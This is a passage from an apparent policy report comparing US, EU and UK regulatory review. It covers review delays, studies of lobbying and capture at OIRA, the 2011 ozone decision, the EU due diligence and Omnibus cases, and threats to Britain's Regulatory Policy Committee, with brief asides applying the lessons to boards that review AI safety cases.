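The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board must issue its opinion within three working days of its meeting. This makes it look much faster than OIRA, but the deadline covers only the last few days of the process. In the sustainable finance case, the Board discussed the first draft 27 days after the department submitted it. The department then spent 70 days rewriting the analysis, and the Board took 28 more to approve it. The Board had the document for 55 of the 125 days the process lasted.

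OIRA would probably have logged one review of 125 days, because it counts the time an agency spends making changes. Other departments also comment during OIRA's review, whereas in the EU they comment after the Board has finished. A fair comparison would count the time from the first submission until the government is free to publish the proposal.

In Britain, a completed review can still reach the public late. The Regulatory Policy Committee published its opinion on the steel bill 50 days after sending it to the business department.

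Earlier review could save time by letting authors deal with objections while they are still doing other work. Suppose a reviewer of the alarm rule wants a survey of how many tenants take out the batteries, and the survey takes 12 weeks. If the reviewer asks for it when the ministry starts work, officials can draft the rest of the analysis while the survey runs. A request made after the ministry has submitted the rule would delay it by the full 12 weeks.

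Early advice can become a second review with no deadline. Some officials told Copeland that they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and that OIRA sometimes gave permission only if the agency accepted every change OIRA wanted. Some agencies' leaders refused to take part in informal reviews because the public could not see what happened in them. The European Board's upstream meetings are less likely to become a second review, because the members' advice is not binding and the department can still submit its draft.

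### Whether agencies avoid review

Review may also affect rules that never reach the reviewer. An agency that expects a hostile review might give up on a rule, which researchers call a chilling effect. It might also split a large rule into several small ones, or understate its cost, to try to avoid review by OIRA.

*Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance" in the Agencies?* (Acs and Cameron, 2013) tests both suspicions on data from 1995 to 2010. Acs and Cameron used the government's official agenda of planned rules to count the rules that 25 agencies started in each two-year Congress. They then calculated the share of each agency's more important rules that OIRA had reviewed. Heavily reviewed agencies should start fewer economically significant rules if review has a chilling effect, and also more small ones if they are splitting rules to avoid it.

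A president controls both OIRA and the appointment of agency heads, so if an agency issues fewer rules under a Republican president, the cause could be tougher review or a new agency head who dislikes regulation. Acs and Cameron therefore included seven independent commissions. Presidents appointed their members, but OIRA did not review their rules at the time. A change that appears in the commissions as well as in the other 18 agencies is more likely to come from appointments than from review.

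They used this difference in a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts the share of an agency's work that OIRA reviews, partly from whether the agency is independent. The second tests whether the predicted share is related to the number of rules, allowing for the agency's past output and the party in power. The table shows the main results and two checks, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, an estimate must be about twice its standard error to count as clear evidence.

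| Sample | Effect of heavier review on economically significant rules | Effect on other rules |
|---|---|---|
| All rules and agencies | −1.83 (2.05) | +0.85 (0.43) |
| Only rules without a legal deadline | −3.07 (2.28) | +0.48 (0.47) |
| Without the seven agencies that issue most rules | −2.34 (1.80) | +0.44 (0.37) |

Acs and Cameron find no evidence that OIRA review discouraged agencies from starting economically significant rules. Under George W. Bush, OIRA reviewed a large share of the rules from agencies with a liberal reputation, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, but these agencies did not start fewer economically significant rules. Agencies did start fewer smaller rules, but so did the independent commissions, whose rules OIRA did not review, so Bush's appointments are a better explanation than OIRA.

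The evidence for splitting is slightly stronger but still weak. Heavily reviewed agencies started more small rules in the main test, but that result is not clear in either of the two checks. Splitting should also have reduced the number of large rules.

These results do not rule out either effect. All three estimates for large rules are negative, as we would expect if either suspicion were right, but they come from overlapping samples and so do not confirm one another. The average agency started only about two such rules in each Congress, so the study could easily have missed a modest drop. The comparison with independent commissions also assumes that a president's appointees have as much influence in the commissions as in other agencies. Agencies reported how large their own rules were, so an agency that understated the cost of a rule would have misled the researchers as well as OIRA.

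Acs and Cameron point out that counting rules also misses improvements. If an agency expecting a tough review cuts a rule's cost from $500 million to $300 million while keeping the same benefits, the count does not change. A similar study of new rules would now be harder. OIRA began reviewing independent commissions' rules in 2025, so those rules can no longer serve as an unreviewed comparison group.

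The law professor Jennifer Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation under Presidential Review* (2013) examines how agencies protect their rules from the White House. Acs and Cameron cite her for the ideas that agencies may move policies into forms that are harder to review, or submit many rules in an administration's last days, when OIRA is too busy to look at them closely. They did not test the idea about timing. Ellig and others found weak analyses in rules from those last months, which would fit that idea, but an agency could also produce weak analyses because it was rushed, without trying to avoid review.

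If AI developers behaved like agencies, they might divide a major upgrade into small updates that each fall below the threshold for a new safety case. A review board could guard against this by adding up the changes since the last case it reviewed. It should also start its log at the first contact with the developer, and record whether each delay came from its own workload, a disagreement or a wait for approval.

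## Lobbying records and draft comparisons

OIRA lists its meetings with people outside government, and many agencies keep the draft they sent to OIRA, which researchers can compare with the published rule. These records help show what OIRA changed in a rule and who wanted the change, which its log of dates can't show. Researchers have used both to look for capture, in which a review is skewed towards the interests of lobbyists, the politicians in charge or the people whose work is under review.

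The meeting log came out of a fight over OIRA's funding. In the 1980s critics complained that businesses were lobbying the office in secret, and its opponents in Congress, led by Representative John Dingell, voted to cut off its funding. As Dudley (2019) recounts in *OIRA Past and Future*, the negotiations that followed led OIRA's head, Wendy Gramm, to sign guidelines in 1986 on meeting outsiders and logging their visits. Clinton's 1993 order required a public log, and OIRA began posting meeting notices online in October 2001.

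### What OIRA changed in 85 rules

GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) examines OIRA's changes rule by rule. Of the 642 reviews that OIRA completed between July 2001 and June 2002, 393 ended with the rule changed, withdrawn by the agency or returned by OIRA. GAO picked 85 of these, from nine health, safety and environmental agencies, and used the agencies' files and interviews with officials to work out which changes came from OIRA.

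| Most important effect of OIRA's review | Rules |
|---|---|
| Changed the rule's scope, impact, or estimated costs and benefits | 17 |
| Returned the rule for reconsideration | 7 |
| Asked the agency to withdraw the rule | 1 |
| Changed the explanatory text | 34 |
| Suggested minor edits or nothing | 20 |
| Returns on procedural grounds, and withdrawals that OIRA did not initiate | 6 |

GAO counts the first three rows as significant effects, for a total of 25 of the 85 rules, or 29%. (The Congressional Research Service describes the same result as "more than a third", which is too high.) OIRA most often affected the preamble, the part of a published rule that explains the agency's reasoning and asks for comments. Such changes can still matter, because a request for comments on a cheaper option may lead the agency to adopt it later.

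The 29% applies only to rules that had already been changed, returned or withdrawn. If OIRA significantly affected the same share of all 393 such rules, that would be about 18% of the 642 reviews. The share varied widely by agency. OIRA significantly affected 20 of the 36 rules from the aviation regulator and from the air and water offices of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but only five of the other 49. The size of the rule made no clear difference.

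OIRA significantly changed 14 EPA rules. In six, the main effect was to delay or remove requirements, and in four it was to add or choose options that were generally cheaper or more flexible for businesses.

One of those four set standards for power stations whose cooling systems draw in water and harm fish. EPA's original approach would have cost $610 million a year and brought benefits of $890 million. OIRA recommended an alternative that would cost $280 million and bring benefits of $735 million. The net benefit rose from $280 million to $455 million, although the environmental benefits fell by $155 million.

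Electricity companies had asked OIRA for part of this change, which let power stations use solutions designed for their own sites. An environmental group had asked for uniform national standards. The meeting log might therefore lead a reader to suspect regulatory capture, although the cost-benefit tables suggest that OIRA was doing its job. Both could be true, since lobbyists sometimes have good arguments, and neither record shows which argument persuaded OIRA.

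Outsiders had contacted OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules that it significantly affected. Regulated businesses or their representatives were involved in all 11 cases, and in seven of them at least some of OIRA's actions resembled what the businesses wanted. Environmental or other public interest groups were involved in three cases, all among those seven, and OIRA's actions did not resemble their suggestions.

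In one of the seven, steel manufacturers and a chemical company objected to EPA's plan to add manganese to a list of hazardous substances in waste. Industry had made similar points in public comments, but EPA had not changed its mind. After the companies wrote to OIRA and met its staff, OIRA pressed EPA to put off the decision, and EPA did.

In another case, carmakers opposed a rule on tyre-pressure warnings because it would have excluded systems that detect a soft tyre from the speed of the wheels. OIRA returned the rule, saying the analysis did not show that the agency had chosen the best option. The agency then allowed these systems as well for a few years. In August 2003 a federal appeals court held that the revised rule went against the intent of the law on tyre safety.

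Businesses did not always succeed. Companies affected by a rule on aircraft repair stations wanted the aviation regulator to restart most of the process. OIRA sent the rule back for unrelated reasons and later cleared it without changes.

GAO could not tell whether the contacts had influenced OIRA, which might have reached the same view without them. An official pointed out that lobbyists often repeat what they have already said in public comments. GAO's figures on contacts cover only the rules that OIRA significantly affected, so they can't show whether OIRA changed lobbied rules more often than other rules.

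The records were incomplete. GAO found two meetings and two letters that OIRA had not disclosed, and many log entries did not make clear which rule the visitors had discussed or whom they represented. Agencies clearly identified the changes made during review for only about 45% of the rules subject to disclosure requirements. The workplace safety agency kept this information out of its public file so that it would not become part of the official record in a lawsuit. In a 2009 follow-up, GAO found that OIRA had carried out only one of GAO's eight earlier recommendations on transparency.

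### Who meets OIRA

Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin (2011) used the online log to study a much longer period, from October 2001 to June 2011, which included 6,194 reviews and 1,080 meetings. Their publisher, the Center for Progressive Reform, is an advocacy group that Steinzor led and that favours stronger regulation. Its summary, *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, reports that regulated industries supplied 65% of the participants and public interest groups 12%, and that rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change.

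The Regulatory Review's *CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context* objects that agencies sent OIRA more rules to review under Obama. This is a fair answer to claims based on the number of rules OIRA changed, but it doesn't explain why industry outnumbered public interest groups by more than five to one at OIRA's meetings.

The imbalance does not prove that OIRA prefers industry, because OIRA meets any group that asks. Businesses may ask more often because each has a lot of money at stake and can pay someone to follow the process. GAO's study describes a similar case from 2001, when OIRA invited the public to nominate existing rules for reform. Of the 71 nominations, 44 came from the Mercatus Center, where Gramm by then ran the regulatory programme. OIRA gave high priority to 14 of these 44 (32%) and to nine of the other 27 (33%). The success rates were almost the same, but Mercatus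 supplied most of the high-priority list because it had made most of the nominations.

Lobbied rules may also have changed more often because lobbyists tend to choose contested rules. Suppose OIRA reviews 1,000 rules, 100 of them contested. Contested rules change 80% of the time and routine ones 50%, and lobbying has no effect on either. If lobbyists ask for meetings about 50 contested rules and 50 routine ones, 65% of the lobbied rules will change, compared with about 52% of the others.

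| | Lobbied rules | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contested rules | 50 | 50 |
| Routine rules | 50 | 850 |
| Rules that change | 65 of 100 | 465 of 900 |
| Share that change | 65% | 52% |

Lobbied rules are about 26% more likely to change, close to the real figure of 29%, even though the meetings achieve nothing.

Earlier research was cautious for this reason. As Haeder and Yackee (2015) report in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, the law professor Steven Croley found in 2003 that most lobbied rules from the 1990s changed during review, but he did not conclude that lobbying caused the changes. Balla, Deets and Maltzman reached a similar view in 2011.

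Both studies relied on OIRA's own record of whether a rule had changed, in which a corrected citation counts the same as a rewritten standard. The Center for Progressive Reform found that 84% of EPA's proposed rules from 2001 to 2011 included changes suggested by OIRA, according to ProPublica. That figure probably comes from the same record. Of the 31 EPA rules in GAO's sample that had changed, OIRA had significantly changed 14, and for seven it had suggested only minor edits or nothing. If OIRA significantly changed the same share of the changed rules over the whole decade, it significantly changed about 38% of all EPA's proposed rules.

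### How much of the text changed

Haeder and Yackee examined the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011 and found that outsiders had lobbied OIRA on 126 of them, or 8.3%. For the lobbied rules, they used free plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft that the agency sent to OIRA with the version it published. The software ignores small changes in punctuation, formatting and order, and calculates the percentage of the text that differs. That percentage averaged 18.4%, with a median of 11% and a range from 1% to 86%.

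By this stage the agency has already dealt with the public's comments, so the difference mostly reflects what happened during OIRA's review. It leaves out any influence that lobbyists had earlier, when OIRA reviewed the proposed rule. Haeder and Yackee therefore see their results as a minimum.

The study used a two-stage method to deal with the problem of contested rules. The first stage estimates which rules attract lobbyists, based on factors such as economic importance, the department and how long OIRA took. The second uses that estimate to correct a comparison among the 119 lobbied rules with complete data, and also adjusts for rule length, the number of earlier OIRA reviews, the number of officials at the meetings and which president was in office.

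The table shows how much more of the text changed with each kind of lobbying. The ranges come from the published standard errors. If a range includes zero, the data do not clearly show an effect.

| Lobbying | Extra change in the text (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional interest group | +0.6 | 0.04 to 1.1 |
| Each additional professional lobbying firm | +1.9 | 0.04 to 3.8 |
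| Each meeting with only industry groups | +2.3 | 0.6 to 4.0 |
| Each meeting with only public interest groups | +5.0 | −1.4 to 11.4 |
| All groups of the same type, compared with a mixture | −3.8 | −11.7 to 4.1 |

The first row implies that about 12 percentage points more of a rule's text will change if 20 groups lobby OIRA than if none do. This is a large difference, given that the median rule changes by 11%.

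Haeder and Yackee conclude that rules change more when only industry lobbies, and that the same is not true of public interest groups. The finding about industry has reasonable support. The finding about public interest groups is weaker, because their estimated effect is about twice as large as industry's but too uncertain to establish an effect. Its uncertainty range contains the entire range for industry. The data therefore can't show that OIRA listens more to industry in a given meeting, though industry can still have more influence overall by holding more meetings.

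Haeder and Yackee had also predicted that OIRA would change more when all the lobbyists agreed, since it could then please one side without angering another. The last row does not support this prediction. The result for industry-only meetings doesn't settle whether it is right either, because that result is based on the number of such meetings, and a rule with ten of them has had more lobbying as well as less disagreement.

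The percentage of text changed is also an imperfect measure of a change's importance. Limiting the carbon monoxide alarm rule to boilers more than ten years old would add only a few words but exempt 120,000 of the 200,000 homes. To check for this, Haeder and Yackee read the changes, scored their importance from one to three, repeated the analysis and got much the same results.

They did not measure whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. In one of their examples, a group asked OIRA to delay when a rule would affect a widely used asthma drug, and the published rule gave an extra year. In another, the union for Social Security judges met with OIRA about a rule that limited the judges' control over their hearings. The published rule replaced a compulsory scheduling scheme with a three-year trial and no longer set a minimum number of cases per judge.

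The two-stage method does not solve the problem of contested rules. A rule that attracts 20 groups is probably more controversial than one that attracts two, and it may also draw more objections from other departments and the White House. None of the factors Haeder and Yackee control for measures those objections directly. They describe their result as an association that may or may not be causal. Their result is stronger evidence than the meeting counts alone, but lobbyists' choice of rules could still explain an important part of the association.

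### Whether central review causes capture or prevents it

Bagley and Revesz (2006) argue that OIRA's supporters openly intended it to create a "rebuttable presumption against regulation", because they believed agencies naturally regulate too much. In *The Case for Abolishing Centralized White House Regulatory Review*, Steinzor (2012) calls OIRA a "one-way ratchet" that weakens protective rules, and wants the president to rely instead on the people he appoints to run the agencies.

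GAO's examples fit the claim about direction, since OIRA's significant changes mostly reduced costs or delayed requirements. But they come from a single year under a new head who saw OIRA as a gatekeeper. If agencies did regulate too much, a fair reviewer would also cut back their rules more often than it strengthened them. To tell bias from correction, researchers would need to know whether the changes left society better off. The power station rule seems to have improved by that test, if the estimates were right. For most of the others, GAO could not find complete figures from before and after the change.

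Any built-in bias at OIRA may be against change more than against protection. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* describes how the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, met OIRA to oppose repealing limits on power station emissions and challenged technical assumptions in EPA's analysis. A group defending a protective rule can use the same meetings as a company attacking one, though a president who has promised a repeal is unlikely to let OIRA block it.

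In *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?*, Livermore and Revesz (2013) argue that several features of OIRA could protect the public from captured agencies. An agency that deals with one industry every day may come to share its outlook or depend on it for information. OIRA reviews rules for the whole economy, so a single industry has less chance to build that relationship. OIRA also coordinates between departments and asks for an analysis that counts costs and benefits to everyone. Its heads have traditionally come from universities, not interest groups.

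Revesz co-wrote both arguments, and they are compatible. A reviewer can be well placed to resist capture and still overlook some forms of it. Livermore and Revesz point out that a captured agency may help its industry by issuing no rule, while OIRA mostly reviews the rules that agencies write. In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), they propose that OIRA also examine outsiders' petitions for new rules. *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, also by Livermore and Revesz, specifies petitions that the agency has rejected or left unanswered. OIRA could then find neglected problems without setting the agencies' agendas.

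The records offer little support for the idea that OIRA corrects captured agencies. The best evidence would be cases in which an agency drafted a rule to suit its industry and OIRA made it tougher. In GAO's main examples, OIRA weakened the rules instead. In the manganese case, the specialist agency had resisted the companies, and OIRA, a generalist reviewer, gave them a second chance to influence the rule.

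But these studies could easily have missed the effect, because they do not include the agencies where it is most likely. Many of the best-known examples of capture come from older commissions that controlled prices and entry in a single industry, such as the railways. Most of those commissions were independent, so OIRA did not review their rules at the time. EPA, which accounted for most of the changes that GAO classed as significant, regulates many industries. Comparing drafts also cannot reveal rules that an agency never wrote.

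Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, thinks that both critics and defenders exaggerate the office's own role. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), he describes the office mainly as a collector of information from other departments. For instance, the agriculture department knows how an environmental rule would affect farmers, and the justice department can spot a legal mistake. He writes that delays usually mean another department's concerns remain unresolved, and that much of the work is technical and done by career officials. He considers some accounts of the office mistaken, including a news article that partly blamed its meetings with outside groups for delays to worker safety rules.

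Several findings support the view that OIRA's review is largely technical. More than 90% of the final rules in Haeder and Yackee's study had no recorded lobbying during OIRA review, so meetings can't explain most of what happens in that review. GAO found no evidence that outsiders had contacted OIRA about 14 of the 25 rules that OIRA significantly affected. OIRA's most common effect in GAO's sample was to improve explanations, as one would expect from a technical review.

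The rules that matter most to industry may still be exceptions. Rules that attract lobbying are more likely to have large economic effects, and even a few changes to them could be worth a lot to the companies involved. Sunstein also calls his account impressionistic, and as the office's former head, he had a reason to defend it.

Sunstein's explanation does not rule out lobbying, either. A trade association can take its objections to a friendly department, which can then raise them in OIRA's review as its own. The log would not record that contact, and comparing the drafts would show only that the text had changed. If this happens often, many objections could have begun with industry, as the critics say, even if Sunstein is right that most come from other departments.

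### Text studies of the European Board

In *Meet the critics*, Senninger and Blom-Hansen (2021) used machine learning and other text analysis to study 673 opinions of the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, and compared almost 100 draft proposals with their final versions. They conclude that the Board is an active watchdog and that the Commission's departments take it seriously.

This is useful evidence that the opinions have some effect beyond the Board's own scores. But departments also consult one another after the Board gives its opinion, so some differences between a draft and the final proposal will come from those discussions. And because the study covers only how departments respond to the Board, it can't show who influences the Board.

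Brigitte Pircher took up that question in a study for the campaign group LobbyControl and the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. AK Europa's *European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board* expresses concern that the Board may favour large industries, citing a law on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains. In a statement published by the German science news service idw, Pircher argues that the Board makes EU policymaking more political behind closed doors. She wants the Board to publish its documents at every stage and to lose any power to block proposals. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the composition of the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board* responds to a non-governmental organisation's complaint about the Board's membership and its contacts with lobbyists.

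The sponsors have an interest in stronger rules for companies, and one disputed law is weak evidence of a general bias. A better test would cover many proposals and compare lobbyists' requests to the Board, including those it ignored, with the criticisms it then made.

By analogy, a board that reviews AI safety cases should log every contact with the developer and other interested parties, what they asked for, and whether the board agreed. It could also save its draft opinion before each meeting and record who suggested each later change. Outsiders could then check whether the board tended to soften its criticisms after meeting the developer, and whether it had good reasons for doing so.

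## Cases in which governments overruled or bypassed review

Individual cases, unlike averages, can show what happens when a government badly wants something that its reviewers or experts oppose, because politicians usually have to explain themselves. A case often shows who made the decision and what reasons they gave. It can prove that a government was able to overrule or bypass review, but not how often this happens, and the best-known cases are well known because they caused disputes.

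### The American ozone standard

Ozone is the main ingredient of smog and damages the lungs. In 2008 EPA set the national limit at 75 parts per billion, although its scientific advisers had unanimously recommended 60 to 70. The agency reconsidered the limit under President Obama. Its head, Lisa Jackson, chose 70 and sent the final rule to OIRA in July 2011.

EPA had estimated that by 2020 this limit would cost $19–25 billion a year and bring benefits of $13–37 billion a year. The net effect could therefore range from a loss of $12 billion a year to a gain of $18 billion. But EPA could not lawfully use these figures to choose the limit, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the agency must set such limits to protect health, without considering cost.

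On 2 September 2011 Obama announced that he had asked Jackson to withdraw the rule. Sunstein, then head of OIRA, returned it to her the same day with a letter. He pointed out that EPA had no legal duty to finish the rule at that time and was due to reconsider the limit in 2013. EPA had already started work on the newer science, while the 2011 rule relied on a 2006 review of the evidence. Obama also said that he wanted to reduce the burden of regulation while the economy recovered.

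Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, ran EPA's policy office until the end of 2010, so she did not witness the final decision on the ozone rule. In *Inside EPA* (2014) she describes authority over rules in those years as "ad hoc and chaotic". She argues that nobody was accountable for the result because OIRA's analysts, White House advisers and other departments could all hold up a rule. She also objects that the law did not allow the ozone rule to be stopped for economic reasons.

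In his 2013 article on OIRA, Sunstein agrees that the office often passes on other people's objections, but he considers this a good way to pool what the government knows. The two insiders therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether the arrangement is a fault. Both accounts imply that a letter from OIRA may announce a decision someone else made. In the ozone case, that person was almost certainly Obama, who publicly took responsibility.

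The usual roles were also reversed. OIRA's review was the means by which the president overruled a specialist agency and its scientists.

A federal appeals court upheld the health limit of 75 in 2013, and EPA adopted 70 in 2015. EPA expected the new limit to have annual costs of $1.4 billion and benefits of $2.9–5.9 billion in 2025, excluding California. Both figures were lower than before, partly because other rules had cut pollution in the meantime. Defenders of Obama's decision can say that waiting made the limit cheaper and the case for it clearer, while critics can answer that people breathed dirtier air for longer before the government chose the same limit.

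### The EU's due diligence law

The EU's law on corporate due diligence requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave negative opinions on the Commission's impact analysis in May and November 2021. It objected that the Commission had not shown how big the problem was or considered a balanced range of options. It also saw no clear need for new duties on company directors on top of the due diligence requirements.

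Maroš Šefčovič, the vice-president responsible, let the proposal go forward anyway, and the commissioners adopted it in February 2022. The Commission cited the law's political importance and the need to act quickly. It also said it had supplied more evidence and narrowed the proposal by dropping most of the planned duties for directors and leaving out small firms.

The Board's statistics record two failures for this file, but the review probably had some effect on the proposal. The public could also read the Board's objections next to the Commission's reply.

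Campaign groups complained that business lobbyists had contacted the Board about the law and that the Board's criticisms resembled the lobbyists' own. As with OIRA's visitors, the resemblance does not prove influence, since an impartial reviewer who wanted solid figures might have written much the same opinion. The Board's usual test may also be a poor fit for this kind of law, because European companies can calculate what they will spend on checking suppliers, while many of the benefits go to workers and communities outside the EU and are hard to price.

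The Parliament and the member states limited the law to larger companies than the Commission had proposed, and it took effect in July 2024.

### The EU's simplification packages

Seven months later, on 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed to cut the law back as part of Omnibus I, a package that also reduced companies' duty to report on sustainability. The Commission had introduced the law against the Board's advice. This time it did no full impact analysis, so the Board had nothing to review.

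The Commission did not hold a public consultation either. It invited organisations to a closed roundtable on 6 February. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examine the meeting in *By invitation only*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the list of participants were businesses or their representatives, and 13 called themselves non-governmental organisations. Twelve organisations on the list were missing from the EU's register of lobbyists. The Commission did not publish the list, and the campaigners obtained it only 17 months later, through a formal request for documents.

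Industry dominated OIRA's meetings about as much as it did the Commission's roundtable. But OIRA meets anyone who asks, while the Commission chose its guests, so the Commission bears more responsibility for who attended.

The final law, adopted in February 2026, applies to fewer companies and no longer requires them to adopt a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy. Kergueno and colleagues find that it closely reflects what a narrow group of companies wanted. They also quote ExxonMobil, which met the responsible commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, the day before the roundtable and later claimed that the due diligence law was "modified because of our advocacy". But companies have reasons to exaggerate their influence, and the commissioners had promised to cut red tape before the roundtable. The meetings show who had access but not whether a more balanced guest list would have produced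 a different law.

The Commission hurried mainly because companies were already paying to prepare for rules it intended to change. It estimated that the package would save them about €6.3 billion a year in administrative costs. A normal review would have delayed the proposal, because the Board wants a draft four weeks before it meets and the Commission presented the package 20 days after the roundtable.

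Postponing the existing deadlines was much more urgent than making the package's permanent cuts. The Commission had put the postponement in a separate proposal, which the Parliament and the member states passed within two months, in April 2025. Once companies knew they had more time, the argument for skipping an impact analysis of the permanent cuts was much weaker. Those cuts took another ten months to become law, long enough for the Commission to have written an analysis and sent it to the Board.

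In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration, a failure to follow proper administrative standards, in how the Commission had prepared the Omnibus package and two other urgent proposals, on farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Ombudsman can recommend changes but can't cancel a proposal, and the Omnibus became law three months later.

The Commission responded by revising its rules in April 2026. The reform creates the lighter procedure for "targeted initiatives" and lets a single commissioner exempt a proposal from consultation. Kergueno and colleagues object that the plans do not require closed consultations to be balanced or open, or limit them to registered lobbyists. On this reading, the Commission is making its exception standard procedure. A written rule on exemptions is still better than none, since outsiders can at least ask the commissioner to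 justify each exemption.

In September, the Ombudsman took up the plans again before the Parliament's legal affairs committee (Anjinho, 2026, *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation*). The EESC, an EU advisory body, also returned to them that month in a debate with Dombrovskis, where members supported simpler rules but asked for greater democratic scrutiny of how the Commission makes them.

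### OIRA's new priorities in 2025

In 2025, President Trump expanded OIRA's review and changed its purpose, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Soon after taking office, he ordered agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, up from two in his first term. He also brought independent regulators under OIRA's review for the first time.

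The extension to independent regulators could, on its own, improve their analysis. Trump also kept Clinton's 1993 order on review and restored the guidance on impact analysis that had applied before President Biden revised it. Agencies must still justify costly new rules with an analysis.

In his October 2025 memo, Clark, then acting head of OIRA, encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses. If a regulation is unlawful on its face, he suggested, an agency can repeal it without first asking the public for comments. OIRA's new 14-day limit on reviews applies to repeals of this kind.

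There is a good argument for part of this. An agency should not keep enforcing a rule that Congress never gave it the power to make, even if the benefits exceed the costs. But someone other than the official who wants to repeal the rule should check whether it is unlawful. With no public comments and only two weeks for review, that question may not be examined carefully until it reaches a court, after the rule has been repealed.

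That may be risky for the government too. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. The administration treats this and other recent decisions as grounds for repealing old rules. The 2024 decision does make old rules easier to attack, but it also makes the legal case for repealing them harder to defend. The government now appears to be winning significantly fewer disputes over what a statute means, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

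The centre's director, Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, worried that the memo would reduce "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability". Dudley has long argued for careful limits on regulation, so her objection is not to repeals in general.

In a leaked presentation from July 2025, the administration proposed using AI to examine more than 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026. OIRA completed 449 reviews in all of 2025. One review can cover many regulations, but nobody could have checked the effects of 100,000 repeals in six months.

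The administration put the savings from its deregulation in the 2025 fiscal year at $211.8 billion. Much of the dispute about this figure concerns the benefits that people lose when a rule is removed. The ten-for-one order directs agencies to reduce the cost of regulation, and its accounts do not subtract those lost benefits from the savings.

If a government repealed the carbon monoxide alarm rule, a ledger of this kind would record a saving of £4 million a year and leave out the £6.5 million of harm that the alarms prevent. Repealing a useless rule with the same cost would produce the same entry. The $211.8 billion is therefore consistent with either a very successful programme or a very harmful one, and only impact analyses of the repeals could show which.

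### The threat to Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee

In early 2026, there were reports that the British government might abolish the Regulatory Policy Committee. The committee had already begun to defend itself in a series of blog posts. *The business case for independent scrutiny* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026) quotes the president of the Confederation of British Industry as saying that the committee helps hold the government to its promises on regulation.

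The Treasury minister Lord Livermore confirmed the reports in March. When a member of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee asked him about abolishing the review committee, he replied, "It is something we are looking at" (transcript of *Regulators and growth*, 2026). Jessica Glover, a senior Treasury official, explained that in "a couple of instances" the review committee's work had slowed down changes meant to improve regulation. She added that the review committee had an important role and that ministers might well keep it.

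Glover did not name the changes or say how long they had waited. Two slow cases could justify a faster procedure for reforms of that kind, but they are a weak reason to close a body that received 77 submissions in a year. The government also had a wider political aim. City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog* reports that in a speech that spring the prime minister, Keir Starmer, attacked a "cottage industry of checkers and blockers" and said voters had elected his government to deliver change. This complaint fits the committee poorly, because it has no power to block anything.

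The objections came from groups that often disagree about regulation. Eight business organisations wrote to the business secretary, Peter Kyle, calling the committee's role "fundamental" and pointing out that it costs little and only gives advice. The opposition's business spokesman, Andrew Griffith, compared its abolition to scrapping the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the Treasury's forecasts. In *‘What do they have to hide?’ Ministers must not scrap regulatory watchdog*, he argues that the government was adding to red tape while trying to scrap the body that asks what each new rule will cost.

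Griffith had a party interest in the dispute, and businesses benefit from a reviewer that makes departments justify new burdens. A sceptic might even see businesses' support for the committee as a sign of capture. Other objectors had less to gain. Tracey Brown, director of Sense About Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence, and John Aston, president of the Royal Statistical Society, wrote to the prime minister asking him not to abolish the committee without publishing his plans for public and parliamentary debate (Brown and Aston, 2026).

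They objected in particular to the proposed replacement, under which officials would check some impact analyses after decisions had been made. Brown and Aston put the expected saving at around £500,000 a year. That is about £6,500 for each document the committee received in 2024–25. But the government would lose the chance to correct a mistake before making a decision. If ministers had required alarms in every home, a later spot check might have found that the evidence supported only the narrower rule, but landlords would already have bought the alarms.

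Later checks have some value, because officials who know that someone may re-examine their work have a reason to take care. But these checks work best when they add to an earlier review and when someone outside the government does them.

The committee still exists, but the government has not announced a final decision on its future. On 24 November 2026 its chair, Gibson, publicly criticised four departments for overdue reviews of existing rules. One of the four was the business department, which is responsible for the committee.

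*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), published by King's College London in October, recommends that the government strengthen the committee and create a central office to challenge departments' proposals from the start. The think tank Re:State also wants a watchdog with a broader remit and stronger powers, according to Civil Service World's *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns*. Both argue that Britain has too much regulation and needs to scrutinise it more.

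In the October budget the new chancellor, John Healey, restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central office that had existed in the 2000s. Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that it will sit between the Treasury and the prime minister's office and help cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year.

The executive can't replace the committee, because the two have different jobs. The executive's savings target gives it a reason to accept generous estimates of savings. The target also covers only administrative costs, such as filling in forms. If the ministry dropped the certificate that landlords must file for each alarm, the saving would count towards the target. The target excludes the cost of the alarms themselves, even though landlords might spend far more on them. Kingman and Vadera want the government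 to measure those costs too.

### What separates an override from an evasion

The five episodes contain four different failures of review, and some are easier for the public to detect than others.

| Failure | Clearest example | What becomes of the review | What outsiders can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open override | EU due diligence proposal, 2022 | The reviewer finishes, and politicians go ahead anyway | The objections and the politicians' reasons |
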